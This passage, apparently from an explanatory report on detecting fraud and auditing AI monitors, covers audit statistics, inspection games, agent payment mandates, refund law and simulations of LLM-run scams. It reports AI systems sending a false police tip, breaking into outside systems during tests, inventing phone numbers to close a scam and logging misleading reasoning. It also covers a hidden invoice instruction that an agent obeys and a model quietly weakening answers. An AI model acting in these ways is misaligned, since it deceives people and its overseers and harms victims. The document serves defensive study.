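This is a wide range, but a bank that believed its recall was 95% would learn that the monitor is much worse. A larger sample would narrow the range. Twelve frauds in 8,000 payments would also give a rate of 0.15%, with a range of about 0.08% to 0.26%.

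An audit that finds no fraud is less informative. If the bank checked 2,000 payments and found none, the fraud rate could still be as high as about 0.15% (a common rule of thumb is to divide three by the sample size), or up to 15,000 missed frauds a month.

Even rare mistakes by auditors can account for much of the apparent fraud, because nearly every payment in the sample is honest. An auditor who wrongly calls 1 in 1,000 honest payments fraudulent will report about two frauds in 2,000 payments even if there are none. Two of the three frauds in the example could therefore be errors. The bank should have a second person review each apparent fraud without seeing the first verdict, which takes little work because there are so few.

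The bank can also check a larger share of the payments that scored just below the threshold, where missed fraud is probably most common. It then has to weight each fraud it finds by the share of payments it checked in that group. If it checked 1 payment in 100, each fraud counts as 100, and if it checked 1 in 5,000, each counts as 5,000.

At 15 minutes each, 2,000 checks take 500 hours, or about a month's work for three people. That is a small amount of work for a bank with millions of customers, though thorough checks would take longer and bother honest people. An audit finds only the fraud that an investigator can recognise. If nobody can tell a good fake photo of mould from a real one, the auditor will record that claim as honest, just as the monitor did.

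### When honest and dishonest people ask for the same thing

Intent is hardest to establish when an act is dual use, meaning it can serve harmless or harmful ends. Anthropic describes an extortionist who claimed to have collected bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting security flaws, of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the companies the extortionist had broken into. The extortionist's reports may have looked just like an honest researcher's.

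Malice is even harder to confirm in biology. One researcher used Claude to build an atlas of venom molecules with the stated goal of developing painkillers and other drugs, but the atlas also contained starting points for molecules that paralyse. Another redesigned toxins and told Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports. The researcher could have been hiding a weapons project, but scientists also have ordinary reasons for secrecy. Anthropic says it does not claim that either researcher intended harm.

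Anthropic banned them in May 2026 anyway, for using Claude from countries where it is not offered. Anthropic could establish where someone was using an account much more easily than why. But the bans do not settle whether the intent was malicious, and a scientist doing the same work in a supported country would not have broken that rule.

Anthropic argues that people who state a malicious purpose are usually less sophisticated, since skilled offenders keep their requests plausible. Sometimes even the user doesn't know that their work has a malicious purpose. The Soviet Union's Biopreparat programme employed thousands of scientists to develop biological weapons, and most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive research. Anthropic concludes that no classifier can reliably identify intent in highly technical fields, so the only safe way to offer advanced biological capabilities is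 to restrict them to trusted users.

A monitor can't be used to determine a user's purpose if the trace contains no evidence of it. Vetting relies on questions that are easier to answer, such as who the user is and where they work. However, scientists at Biopreparat, the Soviet bioweapons program, could have answered questions about their intentions honestly and still passed. An employer's reputation is also weak evidence. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

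Vetting also harms people who can't get vetted, such as students, independent security researchers and scientists at small laboratories without a compliance office. They lose access even though nobody has any evidence against them. They are in effect false positives, but no count of false alerts includes them, and many will stop asking for access.

How much they lose depends on what the company gives them instead. According to Fortune (2026), Claude Fable 5 openly redirected restricted biology and cybersecurity questions to a less powerful model. That is a fair compromise for a student with a textbook question, but it does little for a researcher whose problem needs the stronger model.

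Vetting makes sense for a small set of capabilities that could cause a catastrophe. It suits fraud much less well, because the dual-use requests are for emails, product photos and role-play, and nearly everyone who makes them is honest. An AI company could instead ask for proof of permission when a request is unusually risky. A firm that wants phishing emails to train a client's staff can show the contract, and the AI company can call the client to confirm it. This establishes that the client has agreed, though it doesn't reveal anyone's motives.

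A person's behavior after a warning is often better evidence of intent than the original act. A customer who breaks an obscure rule may not have known about it, but if they read a clear explanation and do the same thing the next day under a false name, they almost certainly knew about the rule the second time.

### A false murder tip that nobody meant to send

On 18 July 2026, an AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a message to a website that collects tips about unsolved murders in Philadelphia. The message appeared to come from someone who knew about a case. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) explains that Anthropic had asked the model to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out.

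The police did not find out about the tip until Anthropic notified them on 7 October, 81 days later, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). They found it in the website's records, where it had been marked as spam and not forwarded to them.

The website's records prove that the tip arrived, but only Anthropic's records could show where it came from. A monitor would have been right to flag the tip, because it was false, but an investigator who then looked for a malicious hoaxer would have been wrong. Until recently, a specific false statement to the police almost always meant that a person had lied or made a mistake, but that inference is weaker with AI agents.

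When it is unclear whether a person intended what an agent did, offenders can claim that the agent acted on its own. The best way to test the claim is to read the agent's trace. If an agent sent the police a false tip about a murder, for example, an instruction to "try out this page" would support its owner's claim, while "tell them you saw the killer" would contradict it. Without the trace, the police would have only the false tip and the owner's word.

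A lack of malice does not remove responsibility. Anthropic had let a model act on real websites, and the Philadelphia police said technology companies must prevent their systems from sending false information to law enforcement. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal. That seems a fair description of the outcome, but in Philadelphia the website's spam handling kept the tip from reaching detectives.

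Even a company with complete traces can overlook incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes cases where its models broke into outside systems during security tests. The company first searched about 141,000 traces and found three incidents, but the search missed a set of traces from tests with internet access. After finding a fourth incident in that set, the company scanned 481 million traces for signs such as web addresses and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan picked out. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Most organisations could not afford a search on that scale.

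### Records that nobody can quietly change

A trace is useful as evidence only if people can trust that nobody has edited it. One way to reveal changes is to link the entries with a hash function, a program that turns any text into a short fingerprint. If anyone changes even one character, the fingerprint no longer matches. Each entry's fingerprint also covers the one before it:

fingerprint 2 = H(fingerprint 1 + entry 2)

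fingerprint 3 = H(fingerprint 2 + entry 3)

Someone who alters entry 2 has to recalculate every later fingerprint. The owner of the log could do that, so an outsider, such as an auditor, should regularly receive a copy of the latest fingerprint. If a copy no longer matches the log, someone has changed an earlier entry.

Zhang, Yang and Xu protect their traces more simply, by storing them in a separate environment where agents can add entries but cannot read or change old ones. This prevents agents from altering the record but does not ensure that what they record is true. In one of the simulations, a compromised agent tries to get another agent to destroy a data store by presenting the job as routine maintenance. The researchers warn that such an agent may deliberately log misleading reasoning.

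A log can also lack the information needed to judge an act, and protecting it from tampering does not fix that. To save money, Zhang, Yang and Xu used simple rules to choose which actions a language model would review. The rules skipped two harmful browser clicks because the logs identified each click by a number and did not include the text of the button or link.

*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recommends recording the documents an application retrieves, with their source, author and date, and a fingerprint of the passages the application reads. In the invoice case, a business that kept the file and its fingerprint could show that the hidden instruction was there when the agent read the invoice and wasn't added later to support a refund claim.

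### Registered agents and signed payments

Digital signatures can provide evidence about who sent a request. The sender signs it with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, lets online shops use signatures to recognise approved shopping agents. Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced in April 2025, registers agents and issues payment tokens that link a purchase to the agent and to the customer's permission.

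Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, adds a signed record, called a mandate, of what the customer has authorised. Customers can sign the final basket and price if they are present, or sign instructions in advance, with conditions such as a maximum price, and let the agent buy when it finds a match.

ASIS International calls this kind of checking "Know Your Agent" and warns companies not to let customers' agents in until they can tell honest ones from malicious ones.

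How much a mandate helps depends on its wording. Google designed its protocol for shopping, but the same idea could work for invoices. Suppose the business owner signs a mandate to pay existing suppliers up to £1,000 per invoice, using the bank details on file. The payment to the fraudster's new account falls outside the mandate, so ordinary software can reject it without judging anyone's intent. But if the mandate's only condition is the £1,000 limit, the fraudulent payment will pass every check.

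A valid signature proves that someone with the private key approved a particular text and that the text hasn't changed since. But the key may have been stolen, or its owner may not have understood what the mandate allowed. The signature also doesn't show that the agent read honest information before it acted.

Valid signatures don't prove that the seller is genuine. After the British shoe brand Russell & Bromley closed its website in 2026, fraudsters set up copies, and RUSI cites a report that ChatGPT included some of them in its answers to shoppers. A customer could sign a mandate for a pair of shoes, and a registered agent could buy them from one of these sites at the price the customer approved. The customer would lose the money even though every signature was valid.

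Registering an agent can't show that the customer behind it is honest. An offender can register one, perhaps under the name of someone paid to lend their identity, and then use it to file false refund claims. But registration does give investigators a person to start with, and it makes it more expensive for a banned offender to return.

### Who pays when nobody can prove what happened

If investigators can't find the fraudster, someone else has to bear the loss. RUSI considers who that would be in the invoice case. British rules offer two ways to get the money back, and both assume that a person decided to pay.

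The first applies to unauthorised payments, which a bank must refund promptly. Under the Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it, but the payer can consent in advance. The bank can argue that the owner consented in advance by telling the agent to settle invoices. The owner can reply that permission to pay suppliers did not cover following a fraudster's hidden instructions. RUSI says the rules do not make clear who is right.

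A carefully worded mandate would often settle this. The regulations also put much of the burden of proof on the bank. If a customer denies authorising a payment, a record that someone used the customer's card or login may not be enough to prove consent, fraud or gross negligence. The same should apply to a signed mandate, since a signing key can be stolen as easily as a password.

The other route, available since October 2024, is for customers whom a fraudster tricks into making a bank transfer. It covers consumers, charities and very small businesses. The limit was £85,000 per claim when the scheme began, and the sending and receiving banks split the cost. But the rules refer to a fraudster who uses dishonesty to "manipulate, deceive or persuade a consumer", and in the invoice case the fraudster deceived only the agent. Under English criminal law, a person can commit fraud by lying to a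 machine, so it would be odd for the refund rules to protect only people who read the lie themselves.

The EU's current rules likewise require banks to refund unauthorised payments and to offer more than a login record as evidence that a customer authorised a payment. They generally do not require refunds when customers were tricked into authorising payments. In November 2025, EU negotiators agreed on new rules under which banks would also refund customers deceived by someone posing as their bank. The invoice fraudster posed as a supplier, so even the new rules might not help the victim.

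If neither route applies, the business bears the loss unless it can recover the money from the agent's supplier. This is a poor default, because a small business is the party least able to spot or prevent the attack. A fairer division would make the bank pay when it allows a payment outside the written mandate, and the agent's supplier pay when the agent obeys a hidden instruction that reasonable testing would have caught. The business would bear the loss only if it had ignored a clear warning about giving the agent such broad permission.

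These disputes will probably become more common. RUSI reports that AI agents account for 2.5% of searches at the British department store John Lewis, up from 0.3% a year earlier.

### Reasons and appeals

A person who loses an account or a benefit because of an alert needs to know what they are accused of doing and which rule it would break, and they need a way to respond. Otherwise, an honest person can't correct a mistake that might take two minutes to explain.

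European data protection law restricts decisions that software makes alone and that seriously affect someone. Where it allows them, it generally gives the person the right to get human review and contest the result. The EU's highest court ruled in 2023 that a credit score can count as such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily, and a fraud score might well count too. In 2025 the court added that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of how their data led to the result, and that a complicated formula is not enough. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows more automated decisions but keeps the rights to information, human review and challenge.

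Online platforms in the EU must generally give reasons when they suspend an account for breaking their rules. Larger platforms must also let the user complain for free, and they may not leave the decision on the complaint entirely to software. In Britain, however, a bank employee who tells a customer about a money-laundering report may be committing a crime, so an honest customer with a frozen account may get no useful answer for weeks.

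Companies also worry that explanations help offenders. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the model gave deliberately weakened answers to some requests about developing advanced AI without telling users. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. After complaints, it told Fortune (2026) that it would visibly hand flagged requests to an older model and give developers using its API a reason for each refusal.

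Anthropic said it had hidden its safeguards partly because people can probe visible ones for weaknesses, but that it now considered this "the wrong tradeoff" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The change is sensible, because a user who receives a bad answer without knowing why can't tell what to appeal. A company can tell the user which act was flagged and which rule it was flagged under without revealing the threshold or the features that produced the score.

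Appeals also improve the monitor's labels if the company corrects its training data when someone wins. But a lack of appeals does not show that the alerts were right, as Michigan's unappealed fraud findings showed. An institution that wants to know how often it accuses innocent people also has to reopen a random sample of its uncontested cases.

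## Who gains as offenders and monitors adapt to each other?

When a platform refuses a refund or closes an account, the offender learns that something gave the scheme away and can try something else. Most tests of monitors leave out this adaptation because they use a fixed set of cases. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose, offers some simple models of how both sides adapt.

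### Features that are cheap to fake

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treats spam and fraud detection as a game. The offender can change any feature of a malicious message or payment, but each change has a drawback, so the offender makes it only if the benefit of getting through outweighs that drawback. A spammer, for example, won't change an advert so much that it no longer sells anything.

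A thief's £800 payment from a new phone to a new payee scores 13% in the logistic model used earlier, above the bank's 10% threshold. The cheapest disguise is to steal less, since a payment of about £600 would score just under 10%. A bank that expects this can treat payments slightly below the threshold as possible disguises. In spam experiments, a filter designed to anticipate the spammer's best move often did far better than an ordinary one. However, the simulated spammer acted as if it faced an ordinary filter, whereas a real spammer would soon notice the difference and adapt again.

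Judging by the model, a feature stays useful only if it separates fraud from honest activity and is hard for an offender to change. AI has made many features easier to fake, including well-written messages and convincing photos. Years of ordinary payments are still hard to fake, and so is the arrival of returned goods at the warehouse.

In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) studied what happens when an institution publishes its rule and ordinary people adapt to it too. In their example, a school notices that pupils from homes with many books do well. If the school admits pupils on that basis, parents can buy an attic full of unread books. Hardt and colleagues define such gaming as neither dishonest nor against the rules, so it is close to loophole exploitation.

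Their remedy is to account for the cost of gaming when setting the rule. For example, a platform might skip refund checks for accounts with at least ten past purchases. If a fake purchase costs an offender £3 and the exemption is worth £60, offenders will make up to 20 fake purchases to get it, so the platform should require more than 20. Honest customers with 15 purchases then lose the exemption. If AI agents cut the cost of a fake purchase to £1, the platform has to require more than 60 purchases, which few honest customers will reach.

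Hardt and colleagues prove that a computer can efficiently find a nearly optimal rule when the costs of gaming have a fairly simple form. In general the problem is NP-hard, meaning nobody knows a fast method for it. On spam-review data from a Brazilian social network, their classifier beat a standard one even when spammers did only a little gaming.

### How often to audit

The inspection game models an institution that can check claims as well as score them. Take an online shop that sells £1,000 laptops and pays refund claims unless an audit exposes them as false. The game uses these quantities:

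- g, the offender's gain from a successful false claim (£1,000)
- F, the penalty if an audit exposes it (£9,000)
- k, the cost of making an attempt (zero for now)
- d, the chance that an audit exposes a false claim (0.8)
- c, the cost of an audit (£5)
- L, the loss that the shop avoids by exposing a false claim (£1,000)

If the shop audits a share a of claims, a false claim earns the offender on average:

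(1 − a × d) × g − a × d × F − k

Cheating stops being worthwhile when this equals zero, which gives the audit rate:

a = (g − k) / (d × (g + F))

In the example, that is 1,000 / (0.8 × 10,000), or 12.5%.

The shop also has to decide whether auditing is worth it. If a share q of claims is false, an audit saves q × d × L on average and costs c. The two are equal when:

q = c / (d × L)

That is 5 / 800, or about 0.6%. These two rates form the game's equilibrium, in which neither side gains by changing only its own behaviour. If the rate of false claims fell below 0.6%, the shop would save money by auditing less, and cheating would become profitable again.

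| Change to the example | Audit rate | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5% | 0.6% |
| Penalty of £18,000 | 6.6% | 0.6% |
| Audits cost 50p | 12.5% | 0.06% |
| No penalty | 125% (impossible) | Cheating always pays |
| No penalty, but each attempt costs £900 | 12.5% | 0.6% |

Doubling the penalty in this model lets the shop audit less but doesn't reduce cheating. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) replaces the calculating players with people who copy whoever is doing better. Crime and inspection then rise and fall in cycles. In small populations, chance can eliminate crime altogether, and high penalties make this more likely. Crime can't return in their model once no offenders are left to copy, but new offenders can always join an online platform, so the cycles seem more relevant to fraud than the elimination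 of crime does.

Penalties also reduce cheating more if the institution keeps them. *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) describes a version of the game in which the inspector collects the fine. With the laptop shop's numbers, the audit rate is still 12.5%, but cheating falls to 0.06%, because each false claim the shop exposes is now worth £10,000 to it. The danger is that the shop would also profit from accusing honest customers.

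Cheaper audits are a safer way to reduce cheating, and AI monitors should help a lot here. The 50p audit cuts false claims to a tenth. But the cost of an audit also includes the harm it does to honest people. If the 50p audit wrongly accuses 1% of honest customers, and each mistake costs the shop £50, its average cost rises to about £1.

The shop can do better still by committing to an audit rate in advance. If it announces that it will audit 13% of claims, and offenders believe it, a false claim loses the offender £40 on average, so a calculating offender won't make one. The audits cost the shop 65p per claim, compared with about £6.25 per claim for audits and fraud together in the equilibrium without a commitment.

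*Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) calls this kind of advance commitment leadership. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) shows that it also works over time in a model with a fixed number of inspections, where the inspected party acts legally as long as any inspections remain. The promise is hard to keep because, once nobody cheats, every audit costs money and finds nothing. An organization that already audits a random sample to estimate how much fraud it misses has a second reason to continue.

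This assumes that both sides know the numbers, that offenders care only about average profit, and that they can't predict which claims the shop will audit. It also assumes that exposed offenders pay the £9,000 penalty. If only one in 100 does, the average penalty is £90 and the required audit rate is 115%.

The problem is worst when offenders run AI agents through anonymous accounts. The shop can refuse the claim and close the account, but it can't fine anyone. Even if it audits every claim, one false claim in five succeeds, so cheating is profitable unless an attempt costs at least £200. Registering agents to verified customers could make a penalty possible again.

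*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) combines audits with a published scoring rule. In its main example, a loan applicant can qualify honestly by earning a credential at a cost of 0.6, or fake a statement of assets at a cost of 0.2. Acceptance is worth 1 and getting caught carries a penalty of 1, so a caught applicant ends up 2 worse off than an accepted one. With a 5% chance of detection, the expected cost of faking is 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3, so the applicant fakes. With a 40% chance, it is 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential. The lender can therefore use easily faked information as long as it checks enough of it.

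But once the chance of detection in this example passes 20%, faking is no longer worthwhile, and further audits mostly add false accusations. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti also show that a firm that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations will prefer rare checks with severe penalties, while society is better off with frequent checks and milder penalties. Michigan's unemployment agency is an example of the harm severe penalties can do when the findings are wrong.

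### What an attempt costs now

Scammers used to need a lot of paid or forced labour to talk to victims. In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026) had ten current language models run a common scam in which a seller offers free furniture and collects a delivery fee in advance. The prompt told the model to get $70, or $35 now and $35 on delivery, and to discourage buyers from collecting the furniture themselves, but it never used the word "scam". A second copy of each model played the buyer.

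The buyer paid in advance in 737 of 1,200 conversations, or 61%. Running both sides of every conversation cost at most $18, about 1.5 cents each. The 61% is weak evidence about real people, because the prompts made every buyer want the furniture and agree to pay for delivery once certain conditions were met. But even if only one person in 2,000 paid $35, the scammer would cover the cost of the AI. Most of the remaining cost is for marketplace and payment accounts, which the test left out. Platforms and banks can make these accounts harder to get.

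The models differed widely. Grok 4.7 refused all 120 times. Kimi K3 took money in advance in 99 conversations. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in only 25, mostly because it offered to let the buyer pay on delivery instead. Since an offender can choose the model, the most willing model matters more than the average.

The only buyers who resisted well were those who wanted evidence that the seller was a real person who could be found. They paid in 21% of the conversations in which the model played along. Kimi often persuaded them by inventing a phone number, and all 16 of these buyers who received one from Kimi paid. The test allowed only chat, so they couldn't call the number. Outside the test, a call would have exposed the lie, though an offender can also buy a working phone number.

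A monitor can't rely on the model to notice the fraud either. In 133 of the conversations that ended in payment, the model playing the seller had recognised a possible scam in its reasoning or messages. Sometimes it reassured itself that it intended to deliver the furniture, which didn't exist. In most of the other paid conversations with readable reasoning, the model showed no sign of having noticed the fraud.

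### Groups of malicious agents

Offenders can also run many agents together. In *When AI Agents Collude Online*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2025) placed 10 malicious agents among 100 ordinary ones on a simulated social network. The malicious agents published fraudulent posts, started private chats and asked for money. They could also share information about targets and comment on each other's posts.

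More capable models generally did more damage. Agents running on Llama 3.1 or Qwen 2.5 defrauded 2–4% of the ordinary agents, compared with 17% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 41% for DeepSeek-R1. When DeepSeek-R1's agents could not coordinate in private, the share they defrauded fell to 17%. Nearly all of these models rarely refused, but they are now old. Squire's results suggest that some developers have since made their models much less willing to help with fraud, though the two tests are too different to compare directly.

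Ren and colleagues then tried three defences. The table shows the results against malicious agents running on DeepSeek-V3.

| Defence | Ordinary agents defrauded | Private chats that ended in fraud |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 46% |
| Warning labels on posts and chats | 10% | 50% |
| A monitor that bans suspicious agents | 3% | 7% |
| Ordinary agents warn each other | 2% | 13% |

The warnings probably did little in private conversations. Ren and colleagues interpret the rise from 46% to 50% as a sign that the malicious agents adapted to the warnings. That is possible, but the evidence is weak. Only 10 to 15 ordinary agents lost money in these runs, so one or two chats could account for the difference, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate in chats fell when the warnings appeared.

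The monitor did much better, catching 74.5% of the malicious agents and banning no ordinary ones. It was a language model that scored each agent's risk from its public activity and removed any agent whose score passed a threshold. But the test included only 100 ordinary agents, so the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3%. At that rate, if one account in 1,000 were malicious, only 2–3% of the monitor's bans would be correct. The simulated offenders also stayed away after a ban, which real ones often don't.

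A ban is more useful when it comes early. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in 11% of private chats that Ren and colleagues limited to 5 rounds, and in 60% of those with 40 rounds. But some scams leave less time to act. In Squire's test, buyers who paid typically did so by the third turn.

Better AI can protect victims too. When Ren and colleagues gave the ordinary agents a stronger model, the share of them that DeepSeek-V3 defrauded fell from 11% to 1%. This is encouraging for people who let an AI agent shop for them, as long as the agent's instructions don't tell it to pay too readily. People who answer their own messages don't benefit unless they have an assistant that warns them.

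In a larger network, a smaller share of offenders may be enough to cause a collapse. *WolfSociety* (Zhang, Lu-Liang et al., 2026) simulated a market in which harmful agents spread false information and traded on it. In a market of 100 agents, about 5 harmful ones (4.7%) caused a collapse half the time. In a market of 2,000, it took 44 (2.2%). Doubling the connections between agents lowered the share needed further. Most agents followed fixed rules, so the percentages are specific to the simulation. Still, the result suggests that a platform can reduce the damage by limiting how far new accounts' posts spread, even before it knows which accounts are malicious.

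### Testing against a detector in private

The Russian espionage group in Anthropic's September report used AI agents to test its software against security products and modify it until none detected it. Security products often detect malicious software by looking for known features in its code. In the past, attackers needed skilled labour to replace their software each time it was detected. Anthropic argues that AI has "inverted the cost back onto defenders", because attackers may now be able to replace their tools faster than defenders can learn to recognise them.

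This is probably true of detectors that an attacker can obtain, because every failed attempt stays private. It is less true of a bank's fraud monitor, because an offender can't download the monitor or the customer histories it relies on. Each test needs an account and leaves a record that the bank can study. The espionage group's methods had the same weakness in one respect, because it used Claude to change its software and that work took place on Anthropic's own service.

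Detectors of forged photos and documents are often closer to the first kind, since anyone can privately test fakes on a public tool. Offenders also benefit, without doing any work, whenever someone releases a better image generator, while the detector's developers have to collect new examples. This table uses invented figures for a detector that catches 90% of fakes from older generators but only 50% of those from a new one.

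| Share of fakes from the new generator | Detector's recall |
|---|---|
| 10% | 86% |
| 50% | 70% |
| 80% | 58% |

The detector hasn't changed and would still score 90% on last year's fakes. Confirmed fraud cases won't fully correct that figure, because they leave out the fakes that nobody recognised. A platform that relies on photos should therefore regularly test its detector on images from the newest generators. For expensive goods, it would do better to rely on evidence that no generator can produce, such as the returned item.

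### One success or one mistake

A common view is that offenders have the advantage because they need only one attempt to get past the monitor. If a monitor catches 95% of attempts, an offender who makes 14 independent attempts has a 51% chance of at least one success. Out of 3,600 attempts, about 180 will succeed.

But this assumes that the monitor treats each attempt separately. If it can connect an offender's accounts, one detected attempt may expose them all. Even a monitor that catches only 20% of attempts would then stop the offender after an average of four successes. In this example, connecting the attempts helps far more than raising recall from 20% to 95%.

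The monitor also has to connect the claims in time. If the offender files all 3,600 claims in an hour and the platform pays immediately, the weaker monitor will probably find the group after most of the money has gone. A platform that holds the money for a few days can cancel the remaining claims when it catches the first. AI companies usually lack this advantage, because the harm happens elsewhere and they can't reverse it.

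Offenders can respond by spending money to keep their accounts separate, with different devices, addresses and payment methods. If the monitor catches 95% of attempts and each attempt needs a fresh account, a £1,000 fraud becomes unprofitable when an account costs more than £50. For a 20-yuan fruit refund, the limit is one yuan. Small frauds therefore depend on reusing accounts, which gives the monitor attempts it can link, while offenders committing large frauds can pay for better disguises.

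Monitors also have information that offenders lack. A thief who takes over an account may not know how its owner usually spends money, and a fraudster with a few accounts can't know what a million honest ones look like. Some of this advantage is shrinking, because banks learn less from typing rhythms and mouse movements now that honest customers use AI agents. But records of what people bought, returned and paid for remain useful, and institutions don't have to share them with anyone who might exploit them.

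Offenders can adapt faster than banks. They can switch to a new model on the day of its release and need no labels, legal review or proof that it treats customers fairly. A bank has to consider all of these when it changes its monitor. It can respond sooner by preparing simple measures, such as lower payment limits, to apply while its engineers work on the monitor.

US fraud losses suggest that offenders have been doing well. Consumers reported $15.9 billion in losses for 2025, up from about $12 billion a year earlier, according to figures cited in *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (Satyam, Siadati and colleagues, 2026). The increase may partly reflect better reporting, and many scams don't use AI, but these figures would be surprising if monitors were already winning.

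### Monitors that pose as victims

Defenders can also approach the offenders. A scammer needs somewhere for victims to send money, often the account of a "money mule" who passes it on. In scambaiting, an AI agent pretends to be a victim until the scammer reveals such an account, which a bank can then close. Like a monitor, the scammer must now tell real victims from fake ones by their behaviour, and risks losing real victims by being too suspicious or accounts by being too trusting.

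Satyam and colleagues simulated this contest with baiting agents making up 30% of the scammer's contacts. The agents obtained account details in 23% of their conversations. That rate fell to as little as 2% when only the scammer got better at recognising them, and rose to 52% when only the agents got better at imitating victims. When both sides improved, it reached 37%, and Satyam and colleagues conclude that the arms race favours the defender when both improve at the same pace.

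That conclusion is weaker than it sounds. At the final step of this "equal-pace" path, imitation has reached 0.75 on its scale in the model, but recognition has reached only 0.5 on its own. The two scales also measure different things, so a step on one may be much harder than a step on the other.

The scammer's average profit changed far less than the amount of information the agents collected. The scammer lost money on average only when baiting agents made up 55–60% of its contacts. Real defenders are unlikely to reach that share, since AI lets scammers contact more people at very little cost. When the simulated scammer contacted eight times as many people while the number of baiting agents stayed the same, its profit per conversation nearly doubled.

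Scambaiting looks more useful for finding mule accounts. Every simulated campaign ended because the scammer ran out of mule accounts. Real scammers can recruit more mules, but that takes time and money, so each attempt costs more. Scambaiting agents may also keep up with new scams fairly easily. *Game of Phones* (2026) reports that language models playing the victim in phone scams learned effective counter-strategies from their prompts, without retraining.

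### Should institutions publish how they detect fraud?

Publishing an audit rate can deter fraud, as the laptop shop's 13% rate does, because the offender still doesn't know which claims the shop will check. Publishing the monitor's exact features and threshold is riskier. In the game that Dalvi and colleagues studied, the offender needs that information to find the disguise that takes the least effort.

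Secrecy helps only for a while. Hardt and colleagues point out that information about a classifier may leak, and outsiders can often work out how it behaves from its decisions. They accept that some classifiers may need secrecy to perform well. But an institution should assume that offenders will eventually learn its general method, and choose one that still works when they do. Random audits and features that are hard to fake meet this standard much better than a fixed threshold.

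Anthropic says it publishes reports about past cases partly so that other developers can recognise similar activity on their own services. Offenders can read the reports too. Those in the cases already know that they have lost their accounts, but others may learn which mistakes to avoid. Defenders probably benefit more from reports describing behaviour that is hard to change than from reports listing web addresses or software that an AI agent can replace in an hour.

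Publishing tests has a similar drawback. Squire released the prompts and code for the furniture scam, so any developer can check whether a new model would run it. The release gives scammers little help, because the scam is old and the prompt is simple. But a developer could also train a model to refuse this scam without making it any less willing to run others. Institutions therefore need a second, private set of tests that they change often, and people who didn't build the monitor should write them.
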